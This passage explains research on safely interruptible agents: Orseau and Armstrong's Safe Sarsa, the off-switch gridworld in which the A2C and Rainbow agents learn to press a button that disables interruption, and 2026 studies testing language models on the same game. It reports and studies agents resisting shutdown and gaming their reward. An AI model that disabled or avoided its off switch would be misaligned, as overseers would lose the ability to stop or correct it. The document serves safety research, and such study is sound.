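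In a simple example without discounting, a robot can either do a job worth 0.9 or enter a corridor. In the corridor, going on earns 1 and waiting earns 0, and either action ends the game. Half the time, a person presses a button that makes the robot wait.

| Method | Next action used in the target | Value of entering the corridor | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best one, going on | 1 | To enter |
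| Sarsa | The one taken, going on or waiting | 0.5 on average | To avoid the corridor |
| Safe Sarsa | The one its own policy would choose, going on | 1 | To enter |

An agent trained with Sarsa treats interruptions as part of the task, so it learns to stay where the interruption button has no effect. Orseau and Armstrong's modification, Safe Sarsa, changes the update used when a person overrides the agent, replacing the forced action with one drawn from the agent's own policy.

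Safe interruptibility lowers the robot's reward if the interruptions continue. The robot that enters the corridor then earns 0.5 per game on average, while the one that avoids it earns 0.9. The safely interruptible agent also does not prepare to be stopped. Orseau and Armstrong note that this would be unhelpful for planned interruptions, such as a nightly shutdown, when people would want the agent to leave its work in good order.

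The proofs assume a finite environment in which the agent can keep trying every action in every state. If the button worked every time, the robot might never discover that going on earns 1. The agent must therefore ignore some interruptions at first and obey more over time. One schedule in the paper sets the chance of obeying at step t to 1 − c / log t. With c = 1, the agent would still ignore about 7% of interruptions after a million steps. A smaller c would make it obey more often but give it fewer chances to learn.

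Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all algorithms, including those that search directly for a policy, can easily be made safely interruptible. This matters for game-playing agents because AlphaStar and OpenAI Five both learned with policy gradients. The proofs also don't cover Q-learning with a large neural network, where updating one estimate can change many others.

### The off-switch test

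*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned the problem of interrupting agents into a small game. An agent walks through a corridor to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point for each step. One square in the corridor has a 50% chance of holding the agent there until the game ends after 100 steps. The agent can prevent this by first stepping on a button, which makes the route longer.

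*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the game, gives the direct route as 8 steps and the route over the button as 12. An agent that takes the direct route scores 42 if it is not interrupted and −100 if it is, an average of −29. An agent that uses the button always scores 38. Even if the chance of interruption were only 3%, using the button would score higher on average, because the direct route would average 37.7.

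Leike and colleagues judged agents by a separate measure hidden from them. It counted only uninterrupted games, so the direct route scored 42 and the button route 38. They tested two deep reinforcement learning agents: A2C, which uses policy gradients, and Rainbow, an improved version of the DQN. Across the games where the reward and the hidden measure differed, including this one, both agents learned to earn high rewards but did badly on the hidden measure.

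Rainbow's behaviour is consistent with Orseau and Armstrong's proof, even though Rainbow is based on Q-learning. In their setting, a person replaces the agent's action, and the rules of the game stay the same. In the off-switch game, the square holds the agent in place whatever action it chooses, so being stopped is part of the game. Q-learning then correctly learns that the square reduces its reward. Whether an agent resists interruption can therefore depend on how its designers build the off switch.

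Leike and colleagues describe such games as minimal safety checks. An algorithm that fails in a tiny grid is unlikely to be safe in a more complicated setting, but passing is only weak evidence of safety. The agents trained and played in the same small grid and faced no opponent who could exploit the off switch.

Researchers have since given these games to language models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives the model the grid and a list of possible actions, but no description of the goal, the rewards or the safety problem. This avoids giving away the right answer but makes mistakes harder to interpret, because a model may step on the button without having learned that it disables the off switch. The 2026 study that gives the step counts tells the model how the actions and objects work but not which behaviour is safe, so pressing the button there is better evidence that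 a model avoids interruption.
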